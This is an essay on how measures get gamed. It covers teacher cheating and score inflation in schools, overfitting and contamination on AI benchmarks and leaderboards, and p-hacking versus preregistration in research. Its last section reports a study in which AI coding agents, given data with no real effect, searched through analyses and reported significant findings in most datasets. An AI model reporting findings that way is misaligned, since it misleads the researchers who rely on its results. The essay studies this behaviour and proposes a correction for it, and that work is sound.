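In 2002 Arne Duncan, the head of Chicago's schools, invited the economists Jacob and Levitt to choose classrooms for a retest. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) reports the results for 117 classrooms, 76 of which were suspected of cheating. The rest were controls, some drawn at random and some that had made large gains without odd answers. Three to four weeks after the original test, trained staff gave a different version of it and guarded the answer sheets. A typical pupil gains about 15 points a year on this test.

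| Classrooms | Average change in reading on the retest |
|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | −16.2 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | −8.8 |
| Anonymous accusations | −6.8 |
| Random draw (reading and mathematics together) | −2.3 |
| Large gains without suspicious answers | small rise |

Scores in the most suspicious classes fell by more than a year's progress in a month. Luck can't explain much of that drop. Exceptional scores tend to fall on a second test by chance, but the classes with large gains and normal answers kept their gains. The mathematics results showed a similar but weaker pattern. The district opened investigations into 29 classrooms. Getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong predicted a fall on the retest much better than the other three patterns did.

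Classes that kept their gains on the retest may still have had inflated scores. The retest was another version of the same exam, so a pupil coached in its style would have done well on both. Jacob and Levitt cite evidence that much of the gain under high-stakes testing doesn't carry over to other tests of the same skills.

### Is the cause high stakes or lax security?

The Chicago teachers needed both a motive and an opportunity to cheat, and *The Source of Lake Wobegon* (Phelps, 2010) blames inflated scores on the opportunity. In 1987 John Jacob Cannell, a West Virginia physician, found that elementary pupils in every state scored above the national average on commercial tests. Researchers named this the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town where all the children are above average, and many cited it as evidence that high stakes inflate scores.

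Phelps replies that all but one of Cannell's tests had low stakes in the usual modern sense, because no law or regulation attached serious consequences to them. But their security was terrible. Districts could reuse the same form every year, let teachers see the questions in advance, give pupils extra time and mark the answers themselves. Score inflation was worst in states where pupils generally did poorly, whether or not the state also ran a high-stakes programme. Phelps concludes that lax security causes inflation whatever the stakes. He doesn't deny that scores were inflated, and *Dan Koretz's Big Con*, in Nonpartisan Education Review, calls score inflation real and common.

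He is right that Cannell's data can't show that legal stakes cause inflation, and that loose use of the term "high stakes" has confused the debate. But by his own account, superintendents wanted good scores to advertise and cared a great deal about the results, which gave them a motive to inflate scores. Campbell's law concerns pressure on a measure, and that pressure can come from public embarrassment as well as from legal stakes.

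The best reply comes from Chicago, where cheating rose in particular grades when the city raised the stakes for them. Security alone can't easily explain that unless it happened to get worse in the same grades at the same time. Security also matters, since the false gains disappeared in the guarded retest. But the kind of cheating Jacob and Levitt detect seems too rare to account for broad inflation. If one classroom in twenty cheated and gained 16 points, the city's average would rise by only 0.8 points. And security can't stop a teacher from drilling last year's published questions. Phelps could fairly answer that Texas teachers gave the TAAS to their own pupils, so nobody can say how much of that state's gap came from drilling and how much from cheating.

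The evidence is also thinner than some researchers' confidence suggests. Koretz told an interviewer in 2020 that there weren't many studies but that their results were quite consistent. Nonpartisan Education Review quotes this remark and disputes it, citing decades of research on test coaching.

Pupils may also not try on a test that doesn't count. Klein and colleagues answer that if pupils make equally little effort on NAEP every time, their scores are always too low but the gain is still correct. Only a fall in effort over the years would create a false gap. In Chicago, staff told pupils that the retest wouldn't affect them, and the randomly chosen classes still lost only 2.3 points. This suggests that low effort had little effect on that day's scores, but it can't show that effort on NAEP stayed steady for decades. Random error is a bigger problem when judging a single state. In *Two Watches*,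 less than half of the variation in measured two-year NAEP trends is real. Errors largely cancel in an average over 628 comparisons, but a gap in one state over two years may be due to chance.

### Audit questions inside the real test

Koretz and Béguin concede that differences in motivation could distort trends as well as levels, and that suitable audit tests are often unavailable. NAEP, they note, covers only a few grades and not every year. They propose a self-monitoring assessment instead, which mixes audit questions into the high-stakes test so that pupils answer both kinds on the same day and with the same reason to try.

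Some audit questions cover parts of the syllabus that the test usually leaves out, which should reveal reallocation. Others cover familiar content in an unfamiliar style, which should reveal coaching. If a class does well on the usual Pythagoras questions but badly on one whose answer isn't a whole number, its teacher has probably taught whole-number ratios instead of the theorem.

A lower score on an unfamiliar question does not by itself show inflation, because the question may simply be harder. But if drilling has inflated scores, the difference between scores on routine and audit questions should be largest where teachers had most reason to drill. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (2016) reports three pilot studies that made this comparison on mathematics tests for three grades where earlier research had already found inflation. In many of the trials, the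 difference was related to school poverty and to whether a pupil had just missed the "Proficient" mark the year before. Schools gain most by raising pupils just below that mark to "Proficient", a practice that *Educational Measurement* (2026), a testing handbook, lists as "triage".

The pilots were severely biased towards underestimating score inflation, which makes their positive results more convincing. Other trials found none. Teachers may not have coached pupils for the routine questions in those trials, or the audit questions may have been similar enough to the routine ones that the coaching worked on both.

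## Do contests and AI leaderboards survive entrants who optimize for them?

Developers compare AI systems by running them on a benchmark, a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The scores often go into a public ranking, or leaderboard. A high place attracts customers, money and press coverage, so developers have much the same reasons as the Texas schools did to aim at the score.

Three things can then go wrong, and each can also happen in a school exam. A pupil who can sit the same paper many times, and learns her total after each attempt, can keep the guesses that raised it. AI researchers call this overfitting to a reused test set. A pupil may also have seen the paper beforehand. The AI equivalent is contamination, in which a system's training data contain test questions or their answers. Or she may notice that the examiner likes long answers and pad hers, which is tuning to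 a quirk of the metric. A new paper would expose the first two problems, but padded answers would still earn marks.

### Reusing the same test

Suppose 1,000 systems would each get 80% of all possible questions right, and their mistakes are independent. The luckiest will score about 92% on a test of 100 questions, but about 81.3% on a test of 10,000. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) explains that the typical error in a score shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so a large test protects fairly well against luck.

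A large test protects less well against a contestant who uses each score to plan her next attempt. If the questions have yes-or-no answers and the leaderboard shows exact scores, she can change one answer at a time, see whether her score goes up or down, and work out the whole answer key. (A later section describes the Ladder, an algorithm that limits what she can learn this way.)

By 2019 researchers had spent almost ten years competing on ImageNet, which tests whether a program can name the object in a photograph, and many suspected that some of the progress was overfitting. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked by building a new test as much like the old one as possible. They took photographs from the same website, uploaded at around the same time, and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions.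 Then they ran a decade's worth of programs on 10,000 of the new photographs. These are some of the results:

| Program | Old test (%) | New test (%) | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

Scores fell by roughly 11 to 14 points, but the order hardly changed. The newest programs tended to lose slightly less than older ones, though they should have lost the most if their scores came from years of tuning on the old photographs. On average, a 10-point gain on the old test went with an 11-point gain on the new one. On CIFAR-10, a similar test with much smaller pictures, a 10-point gain on the old version went with a 17-point gain on the new one.

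Recht and colleagues thought the new photographs were slightly harder. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop to how the two sets had been matched. The matching relied on how often people agreed that a photograph fit its label. That measure is noisy, so some ambiguous photographs looked clear by chance and got into the new set. This is the regressional mechanism, here affecting how a test was built. After Engstrom and colleagues remeasured agreement and corrected for the bias, only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

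We can't be sure that a rebuilt test is as hard as the original. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, had avoided this problem for years by splitting each contest's test questions at random into a public and a private part. Contestants answer every question without knowing which part it belongs to. The leaderboard shows scores on the public part during the contest, but scores on the private part decide who wins. Since the two parts are equally hard, overfitting should show up as a public score higher than the private one.

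In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 contests and found little overfitting. In one contest with 35,247 submissions, the two scores were close even among the top tenth. In other popular contests, the gap among top submissions was about one percentage point. Gaps larger than chance would produce were most common among the best submissions, so a little overfitting probably occurred.

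Five of the 34 contests scored by plain accuracy had larger gaps. One had not split its questions at random, and the other four had very little test data. In one of these, the public part had only 90 examples, and in another, about 4,000 examples came from just seven people. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest 10,000 examples as a safe minimum. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found a similar pattern on a smaller scale, in software that tries many settings of a program and keeps whichever scores best. In about 40% of runs, the search passed over a setting that would have done better on new data.

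The Kaggle results led Roelofs and colleagues to question whether limiting the reuse of test sets makes machine learning more reliable. But Kaggle contestants know that a hidden score decides the prize, so overfitting the public part of the test set gains them only a few weeks near the top of the leaderboard. ImageNet is better evidence for their view because researchers there published the visible score and were not judged on a hidden one. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), written by supporters of such contests, describes the results of both studies as a deep surprise.

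### New questions every round

The protein-structure contest CASP never reuses a test. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and entrants predict the shape from the order of the molecules. According to *Methods for the Refinement of Protein Structure 3D Models*, CASP has run every other year since 1994. Laboratories let the organisers use structures they have worked out by experiment but haven't yet released, so entrants can't look up the answers or train on them. Independent assessors judge the predictions.

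The 2024 round drew 110 research groups and over 128,000 submissions on 101 targets, as Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026) report in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*.

CASP's main score, GDT_TS, is the average of the percentages of a protein chain that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true position (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). A protein with 50%, 70%, 90% and 100% within those distances scores 77.5. Moving part of the chain from 4.1 ångströms off to 3.9 raises the score, but the larger improvement from 3.9 to 2.1 does not. *A polynomial time algorithm for computing the area under a GDT curve* argues that using so few cut-offs makes the score less reliable.

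There is slight evidence that developers tune to this score. *Sorting protein decoys by machine-learning-to-rank* tested programs that pick the best of several candidate structures. On data from the 2014 round, the programs did better when judged by GDT_TS than by a rival measure, which the paper attributes to GDT_TS being the contest's official metric. On another set of proteins, the choice of measure made no difference.

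CASP's assessors have recorded the limits of the GDT_TS score, which is different from catching entrants who exploit them. *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* reports that in the seventh round, assessors of one category could use GDT_TS to draw up a shortlist but had to look at the structures to settle the final order. The same round introduced a version of the score with cut-offs half as large, to detect finer improvements. Entrants have less reason to exploit a quirk of the score for a few points if an expert will look at the structures afterwards.

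Two later results also suggest that the scores were hard to inflate. In one category of the tenth round, teams had to improve a structure that was already fairly good. *Evaluation of predictions in the CASP10 model refinement category* compared 36 teams on several measures together and names only five groups that beat a naive baseline. If there had been an easy way to raise the score, more teams should have found it. For complexes, in which several proteins fit together, a sister organisation, CAPRI, ranks the same entries by a different formula. *Impact of AlphaFold on structure prediction of protein complexes* reports only minor differences between the rankings, especially near the top. Teams that had tuned heavily to one formula would probably have ranked lower on the other.

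In 2020 a deep learning system called AlphaFold2 largely solved structure prediction for single proteins. Scores on single proteins barely moved in 2024, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues think most predictions now match the experimental structures about as closely as experimental error allows. For three targets that year, an assessor used the predictions to suggest corrections to the experimental structures. Most RNA predictions were still poor unless a related structure was already known. So after thirty years the contest still separates solved problems from unsolved ones. CASP has called for new targets for a 2026 round.

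The drawback of fresh questions is that some rounds are easier than others. Scores for protein complexes rose a little between 2022 and 2024, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues warn that easier targets may explain part of the gain.

### Chatbot Arena and the best of many tries

Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, gets new questions from the public all day. A user types a question, sees answers from two unnamed AI models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the gap between two models' ratings determines each one's chance of winning. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time. Developers can learn what voters like even though they can't memorise future questions.

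In April 2025 Meta's new model, Llama 4 Maverick, reached second place on LMArena's leaderboard. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a press report, says users were confused because they thought it was worse than models ranked below it. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena then said that the listed model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer.

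Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before releasing Llama 4. Google had tested 10 over three months. A developer could see each variant's rating and publish only the best. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which had an interest in the outcome because it enters its own models, but they tested the effect directly by entering two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

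LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap. They do, but that doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer who is allowed to discard the lower score benefits from the noise, and benefits more when the noise is larger.

How much a developer gains is less clear. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports inconsistent results from its simulation, with a benefit of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena points out that the size of the benefit depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Luck alone could plausibly produce that gain, because 3,000 votes leave an error of about 6 points in a rating, so the luckiest of 50 identical models would be rated roughly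 14 points too high. A model with an 11-point lead wins less than 52% of votes, and new votes after release would remove the lead.

If a developer tests 27 models that really differ and picks the one voters like best, fresh votes don't remove that model's advantage. LMArena doesn't think they should. It argues, as quoted in The Decoder, that if testing helps developers suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". This argument is right for a reader who wants to know which chatbot the site's users prefer, but someone choosing a model for accurate medical summaries needs different information. The complaints about Maverick also suggest that popularity on the site can be a poor guide even to how much people like a model in ordinary use.

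Developers also receive the questions that users put to their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of all the data. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while other tasks gained little. LMArena replies that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't show a gain on the Arena itself. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the Arena. But, as with answer length, a correlation across existing models needn't hold for a model trained to do well on one of the tests. The experiment makes it likely that training on Arena data inflates Arena scores, but it doesn't measure that effect.

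The operators have since changed some rules. Arena's policy in force in April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, treats a rating from private testing as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. The site also removes a model tested before release if the public version differs, and lists the models it has retired. These rules address scores that are high by luck and substitutions like Maverick's. Developers may still test several variants in private and withdraw the ones they don't like. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every score and to cap private testing at, for example, three variants at a time.

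### How two coding benchmarks ended

In SWE-bench, an AI system has to fix real bugs from 12 open-source projects. A fix counts if it passes the tests written for the original programmers' solution and tests that check that nothing else has broken. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which soon became a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: faulty tests, which lower scores, and contamination, which raises them.

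Faulty tests mostly lowered scores. The audit covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. One test requires a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Other tests check for features that the description leaves out. The faulty problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, so a system that solved every fair problem and none of these would score about 84%. The best reported score was already 80.9%, which left an honest developer only about three points to gain.

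The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the problems that o3 could solve. An audit that looks only at failures also can't find false accepts.

Contamination raised scores. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem doesn't mention, and the model's written reasoning included roughly which version of the software had introduced it. Badly written tests like this help detect contamination, because a system can hardly pass them without having seen the answer. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over 15 rounds. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem text, for some problems.

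This is strong evidence that the answers had leaked, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how much the leak raised scores. Its evidence therefore doesn't fully support its conclusion that higher scores no longer reflected meaningful gains in real coding ability.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, with longer and more realistic tasks. The leading score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents under human supervision had found 27.4% of the tasks broken, and engineers in a separate review had found 34.1% broken. Many tests were again too strict, but some were too lax and passed incomplete fixes. The engineers identified lax tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, more than twice the agents' figure.

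If the engineers were right, 65.9% of the tasks were sound, so a system that scored 80.3% must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 14% of the benchmark. Lax tests can explain some of those passes, but others would have required a lucky guess about an unstated requirement or a memorized answer. Broken tasks can't account for the whole 57-point rise, though. Even if the first system had failed every broken task and the last had passed them all, 23 points would have come from tasks the engineers hadn't marked as broken. Contamination could explain part of that too, although OpenAI had found it much rarer on SWE-bench Pro, where no model could reproduce a complete fix. Much of the improvement was therefore probably real, but the benchmark could no longer measure its size well.

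### Comparing the designs

| Checker | Are the answers secret? | Are the questions new? | Attempts | Who scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | Yes | In each contest | Many public scores, one final score | Kaggle |
| ImageNet | No | No | Unlimited | The researchers themselves |
| CASP | Until the round ends | In each round | No score before the deadline | Organisers and independent assessors |
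| Chatbot Arena | No fixed answers | Constantly | No fixed limit on private variants | Users' votes |
| SWE-bench Verified and Pro | No | No | Unlimited | Mostly the developers |

ImageNet's ranking held up with none of these protections, while SWE-bench Verified lasted only about eighteen months as OpenAI's preferred measure. The most likely reason is that AI systems now learn from different data. The ImageNet programs learned from a separate set of training photographs, so they wouldn't be exposed to the test answers unless someone cheated. A language model learns from a large part of the public internet, including the bug fixes that SWE-bench uses as answers, so it can learn those answers without anyone intending it. The encouraging 2019 results on reused tests are therefore weak evidence about tests whose answers are online.

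Keeping questions secret prevents such leaks, but it also stops outsiders from finding bad questions. Engineers could find the faults in SWE-bench because its tasks were public. Benchmarks for formal proofs also have faulty items, as a later section describes. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses the risks of relying on organisations that hide part of how they evaluate models. CASP largely avoids this trade-off by keeping its answers secret only until the round ends, but it needs a steady supply of unpublished experiments.

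Limiting the number of attempts seems to matter less than whether entrants can see the deciding score before choosing which attempt counts. Thousands of tries did little harm on Kaggle, where contestants couldn't see the score that decided the prize. On Chatbot Arena, developers could see the ratings that mattered before choosing which model to release.

Independent scoring helps only if the test is sound. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, reports in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it ran the benchmark itself and reproduced the results OpenAI had reported for one of its models. This suggests that OpenAI reported its results honestly, but both sets of runs used the same broken tasks. (Some developers also fund the benchmarks used to evaluate them, which a later section discusses.) CASP's assessors do more than rerun a program. In one round, they tried different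 measures in three new categories and recommended which measures the organisers should use in the next round, according to *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024*.

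## Does preregistration stop researchers from searching for significant results?

A developer who tests 27 versions of a chatbot and releases the one with the best rating gets a rating that is partly luck. Researchers can do much the same by analysing their data in different ways until one analysis gives a significant result, then publishing that analysis. This is called p-hacking. In much of social science and medicine, a result is significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the chance of a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is really no effect, so a test of a useless treatment has a 5% chance of giving a significant result. The threshold acts as a checker because journals are more willing to publish significant results.

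Suppose a team tests a tutoring programme that has no effect, and measures five unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of no false positives is 0.95⁵, or 77%, so the chance of at least one is 23%. With twenty outcomes it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A reader who sees only the outcome that passed will think the chance was 5%. Real outcomes are usually related (a less anxious pupil probably sleeps better too), so the figure for twenty of them lies between 5% and 64%.

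Researchers can also p-hack without meaning to. Someone might look at the data, notice that the girls seem to have improved, and test only the girls. If the boys had seemed to improve instead, she would have tested them, so she had at least two chances to find a significant result even though she ran only one test.

Preregistration is meant to prevent this. The team publishes a dated plan of its hypotheses and methods before it sees the data. If the plan names one outcome and one test, and the team sticks to it, the chance of a false positive is 5% again.

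### Five loopholes

The simplest loophole is a vague plan. Suppose the team registers the hypothesis "tutoring improves pupils' wellbeing". It has five wellbeing questionnaires and two follow-up dates, and can include or leave out pupils who skipped most sessions. That makes 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 analyses, all of which match the registration. To remove the choice, the plan would have to specify the questionnaire, the date, which pupils to include and the statistical test.

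*Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) examined every article that earned a "Preregistered" badge from the journal *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017. Nobody had reviewed the plans before the journal awarded the badges. Of 38 plans, seven had too little detail to compare with the published study, and six of those contained no statistical analysis. For another four, it wasn't clear which document was the final plan.

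Researchers can also depart from a good plan without telling anyone. Among the 27 studies that Claesen and colleagues could check, two followed the plan in every respect and one disclosed all its departures. The other 24 had at least one departure that the article didn't fully disclose. These were the most common kinds:

| Part of the plan | No departure | All departures disclosed | Undisclosed departure |
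|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 16 | 6 | 5 |
| Rules for excluding participants | 10 | 5 | 12 |
| Statistical analysis | 9 | 5 | 13 |

Many departures were probably harmless. One team planned to test 80 children, tested 81 by mistake and admitted it. Claesen and colleagues gave researchers the benefit of the doubt whenever a plan and an article could be reconciled, so they are more likely to have missed departures than to have invented them. But they didn't measure whether the changes made results more significant, so their figures show how often a badge would have misled a reader about the plan, not how often researchers p-hacked. The sample is also small and comes from one journal's first years of awarding badges.

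Switching outcomes is a more serious departure. A team might register anxiety as its main outcome, find no effect, and then report sleep as though it had been the main outcome all along. Claesen and colleagues describe this as prevalent in clinical trials, where registration is already the norm. The COMPare project checked new trials in leading medical journals against their registered outcomes and wrote to the journals about the discrepancies. Some published the letters and others refused. Anyone can detect switching by comparing an article with its public plan, but editors don't have to correct the article.

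A team could also register twenty different predictions and cite only the one that came true. A reader who followed the link would find a perfect match. This practice is hard to count because the other nineteen registrations would look like abandoned studies. Two of the studies in the *Psychological Science* sample had so many versions and partial updates that nobody could reconstruct the final plan. This looks like disorganization rather than fraud, but it would make fraud hard to detect.

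Finally, researchers can register after they know the results. The American Economic Association (AEA) runs a registry for randomised trials that accepts late entries. *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2022) cites a count from January 2020 in which only 1,153 of about 2,165 registered trials were preregistered. The paper also found that only 29 of 314 articles in 15 journals reported trials registered before they started. From January 2018 the AEA's journals required authors to register every field experiment they submitted, yet the paper found that only 35% of the test results in those journals came from trials registered before their listed end date. Some of those articles were presumably submitted before the rule began. Researchers who registered late may or may not have seen their results first.

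### Do registered studies look less p-hacked?

If researchers p-hack, results should pile up just past the significance threshold. Statisticians often express a result as a z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error, and a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a z-statistic of 1.96. A caliper test counts how many of the results in a narrow band around 1.96 fall on the significant side.

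Brodeur and colleagues collected 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials published in leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. Among the statistics between 1.46 and 2.46, those from preregistered trials were about as likely to be significant as those from other trials. The difference was under two percentage points and could easily have been due to chance. Three other methods also showed little or no difference.

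Registering a trial in economics can mean little more than announcing it. The AEA registry also lets researchers add an analysis plan, which should state which hypotheses they will test and how. Among preregistered trials, the share of results in the band that were significant was about 10 percentage points lower for trials with a plan than for those without one. Publication bias was also weaker for trials with a plan, where significant results were 1.38 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones, compared with 2.09 times for trials without one.

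This fits the idea that only detailed commitments constrain researchers, but it doesn't prove it, because economists who write a plan may be the ones who wouldn't have p-hacked anyway. On the other hand, Brodeur and colleagues counted a plan as complete if the team had uploaded any write-up before the trial ended, without judging how detailed it was. Detailed plans may therefore have a larger effect than the 10-point difference suggests.

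Preregistration also had less bias to correct in randomised economics trials than it would have in studies using other methods. Across the whole sample of trials, a significant result was 1.65 times as likely to be published as an insignificant one. Some of the same researchers had earlier estimated a ratio of 4.72 for studies using instrumental variables, a method that tries to find causes without an experiment and leaves the analyst more choices. Preregistration might help more in those studies, but it is harder to enforce when the data already exist.

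The results for psychology are similarly disappointing. When researchers matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 others on related topics, 69% of the results in the preregistered group were positive, compared with 68% in the other group. Effects were somewhat smaller in the preregistered group, but not by enough to rule out chance. The preregistered studies had larger samples, with a median of 216 participants against 116, and 55% of them based the sample size on a calculation of how many participants they needed, against 23%. Studies with larger samples detect more real effects, which could have hidden a fall in false positives, but adjusting for sample size did not change the result. Preregistration seems to have led psychologists to plan better studies, but there is no clear evidence that it made them search less for significant results.

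The evidence from medicine is more encouraging. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin found that null results became much more common in large trials funded by the American government's heart institute after registration became mandatory. We would expect this if earlier teams had been choosing their main outcome after seeing the data. But other things changed over the same years. For instance, if ordinary care for heart patients improved, new treatments would have had a harder time beating it.

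Brodeur and colleagues also cite an unpublished study by Albert Fang and Macartan Humphreys, who compared p-values in medical journals before and after the journals began requiring registration. They found no change near the significance thresholds. The two findings can both be right, because a trial may report a null result on its registered main outcome and still report many secondary results that are barely significant.

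### Accepting a study before the results exist

An ordinary preregistration limits what researchers can do but leaves them with the same reasons to want a significant result. A Registered Report is a type of article that changes those reasons, because publication no longer depends on the p-value. The researchers send a journal their question and methods before they collect data. Reviewers criticise the plan, and the journal promises to publish the study whatever the result, provided the team carries it out properly.

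Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles. In each article, they identified the first hypothesis that the authors said they tested, and recorded whether the authors claimed support for it. The authors did so in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the Registered Reports.

Researchers choose the format, which weakens this comparison. Someone who doubts a famous finding and wants to repeat the experiment has more to gain from guaranteed publication than someone who expects a striking positive result. If Registered Reports test hypotheses that are less likely to be true, they would produce fewer positive results even if nobody p-hacked.

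As a rough estimate, suppose a typical study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false positive. If 52% of the hypotheses in Registered Reports are true, the rate of positive results will be 0.52 × 80% + 0.48 × 5%, or 44%. If every hypothesis in the ordinary articles is true, their rate will be 80%. The choice of hypotheses could therefore explain at most 36 points of the 52-point gap, leaving at least 16 unexplained.

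Some of those 16 points may come from journals rejecting null results or researchers never writing them up, rather than from p-hacking. Registered Reports prevent both. Scheel's team also counted partial support as support. The matched comparison of 193 pairs counted nearly every test in an article instead of just the first hypothesis, and the positive rate was only 68% even in the ordinary studies. The counting method therefore affects the positive rate about as much as the effect being measured does.

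### Is a plan any use if researchers can depart from it?

Researchers sometimes have to change their plans, for example because too many participants drop out or the data violate an assumption of the planned test. Most supporters of preregistration accept this and ask only that researchers disclose the change.

The psychologist Mark Rubin argues that this concession undermines one of the main reasons for preregistering, which is to let readers judge how severe a test was, meaning how likely it was to expose a false hypothesis. Severity is usually taken to depend on the error rate of the whole procedure, including what the researchers would have done with different data. If the plan is really "do this, unless something comes up", readers don't know what else might have come up or how the team would have responded. The 5% error rate applies to a procedure that the team was never committed to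 following.

Rubin is right that the exact error rate is lost, but readers can still learn a good deal from the plan. If researchers report both the planned analysis and the new one, readers can see whether the conclusion depends on the change. Claesen and colleagues quote a study that excluded eight participants under a registered rule and four more who clearly hadn't followed the instructions. The study's researchers said that the second rule wasn't in the plan and that putting the four back changed none of the results. Even if they would have reported whichever analysis was significant, the chance of a false positive could not have exceeded 10%, or 5% for each analysis. Without the plan, readers would have had no reason to ask about those four people and would not have known how many other exclusion rules the team had tried.

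This reply depends on disclosure, which was incomplete in 24 of the 27 studies. It also doesn't help when the planned analysis is impossible to run, because the reader then has nothing to compare.

### AI agents that look for findings

Rubin's question about what a researcher would have done with different data has no certain answer when the researcher is human, because nobody can rerun her on data she didn't get. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) studies coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run their own analysis code. The question can have a certain answer for such an agent, because you can reset the agent, give it different data and see what it does.

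The test used data from an invented trial of an employment support programme with 2,000 participants, built so that the programme had no effect. The data contained nine outcomes, each measured at two dates, and the agent could choose the outcome, date, participants and model details. The agent was prompted for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study. OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in 97 of 99 datasets. Across four leading agents, the rate ranged from 54%, for Claude Opus 5.5, to 98%.

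Testing all 18 outcomes and reporting the best would produce a false positive at most about 60% of the time if the outcomes were independent (1 − 0.95¹⁸). GPT-6-Luna must have searched more widely, for example by trying different groups of participants. Its false-positive rate was just as high on data from three real economics papers, after the researchers had shuffled the treatment or added a fake one so that no effect existed.

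The agents' code was sound. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran the agents' chosen analyses on fresh data with no effect, the results were significant between 4.1% and 5.9% of the time, as they should be. An expert checking the code line by line would have found nothing wrong, because the error was in how the agents chose the analysis. Some agents tried to correct for having run many tests, but this didn't work because the list of tests they corrected for also depended on the data.

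The prompt invited a search, although it also instructed the agent to explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how an agent behaves when it has to test one hypothesis in one specified way. Gunsilius and colleagues say that fully specifying the analysis in advance would avoid the problem, but that people rarely use agents this way.

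Their alternative is to replay the agent on many small random samples of the original data. They first run the agent's chosen analysis on each sample, to sort those where it gives a p-value as low as the original from those where it doesn't. Then they let a fresh copy of the agent loose on samples of both kinds and count how often it picks the same analysis again. If *p* is the original p-value, and *a* and *b* are the shares of favourable and unfavourable samples in which the agent picks that analysis, then

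*corrected p = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)*

An agent that ignores the results picks the analysis equally often in favourable and unfavourable samples, so *p* doesn't change. But if *p* is 0.01 and the agent picks the analysis in 10% of favourable samples and 0.3% of unfavourable ones, the corrected p-value is about 0.25, which is not evidence of an effect.

The correction works, but it misses real effects that an ordinary preregistered test would find. This is how often each approach reported a significant result when the programme truly raised employment by different amounts:

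| True effect on employment | Test chosen in advance | Agent's own p-value | After replay correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% (by design) | 98% | 2% |
| 6.2 percentage points | 79% | 100% | 49% |
| 9.6 percentage points | 99% | 100% | 88% |

The correction is for researchers who don't yet know which outcome they care about; those who do should register that outcome and test it. The correction took 240 extra runs of the agent for each finding in the table, and it assumes that the human wrote the prompt without looking at the data. Someone who rewords the prompt until she likes the answer is p-hacking in the old way, and replaying the agent won't reveal it.

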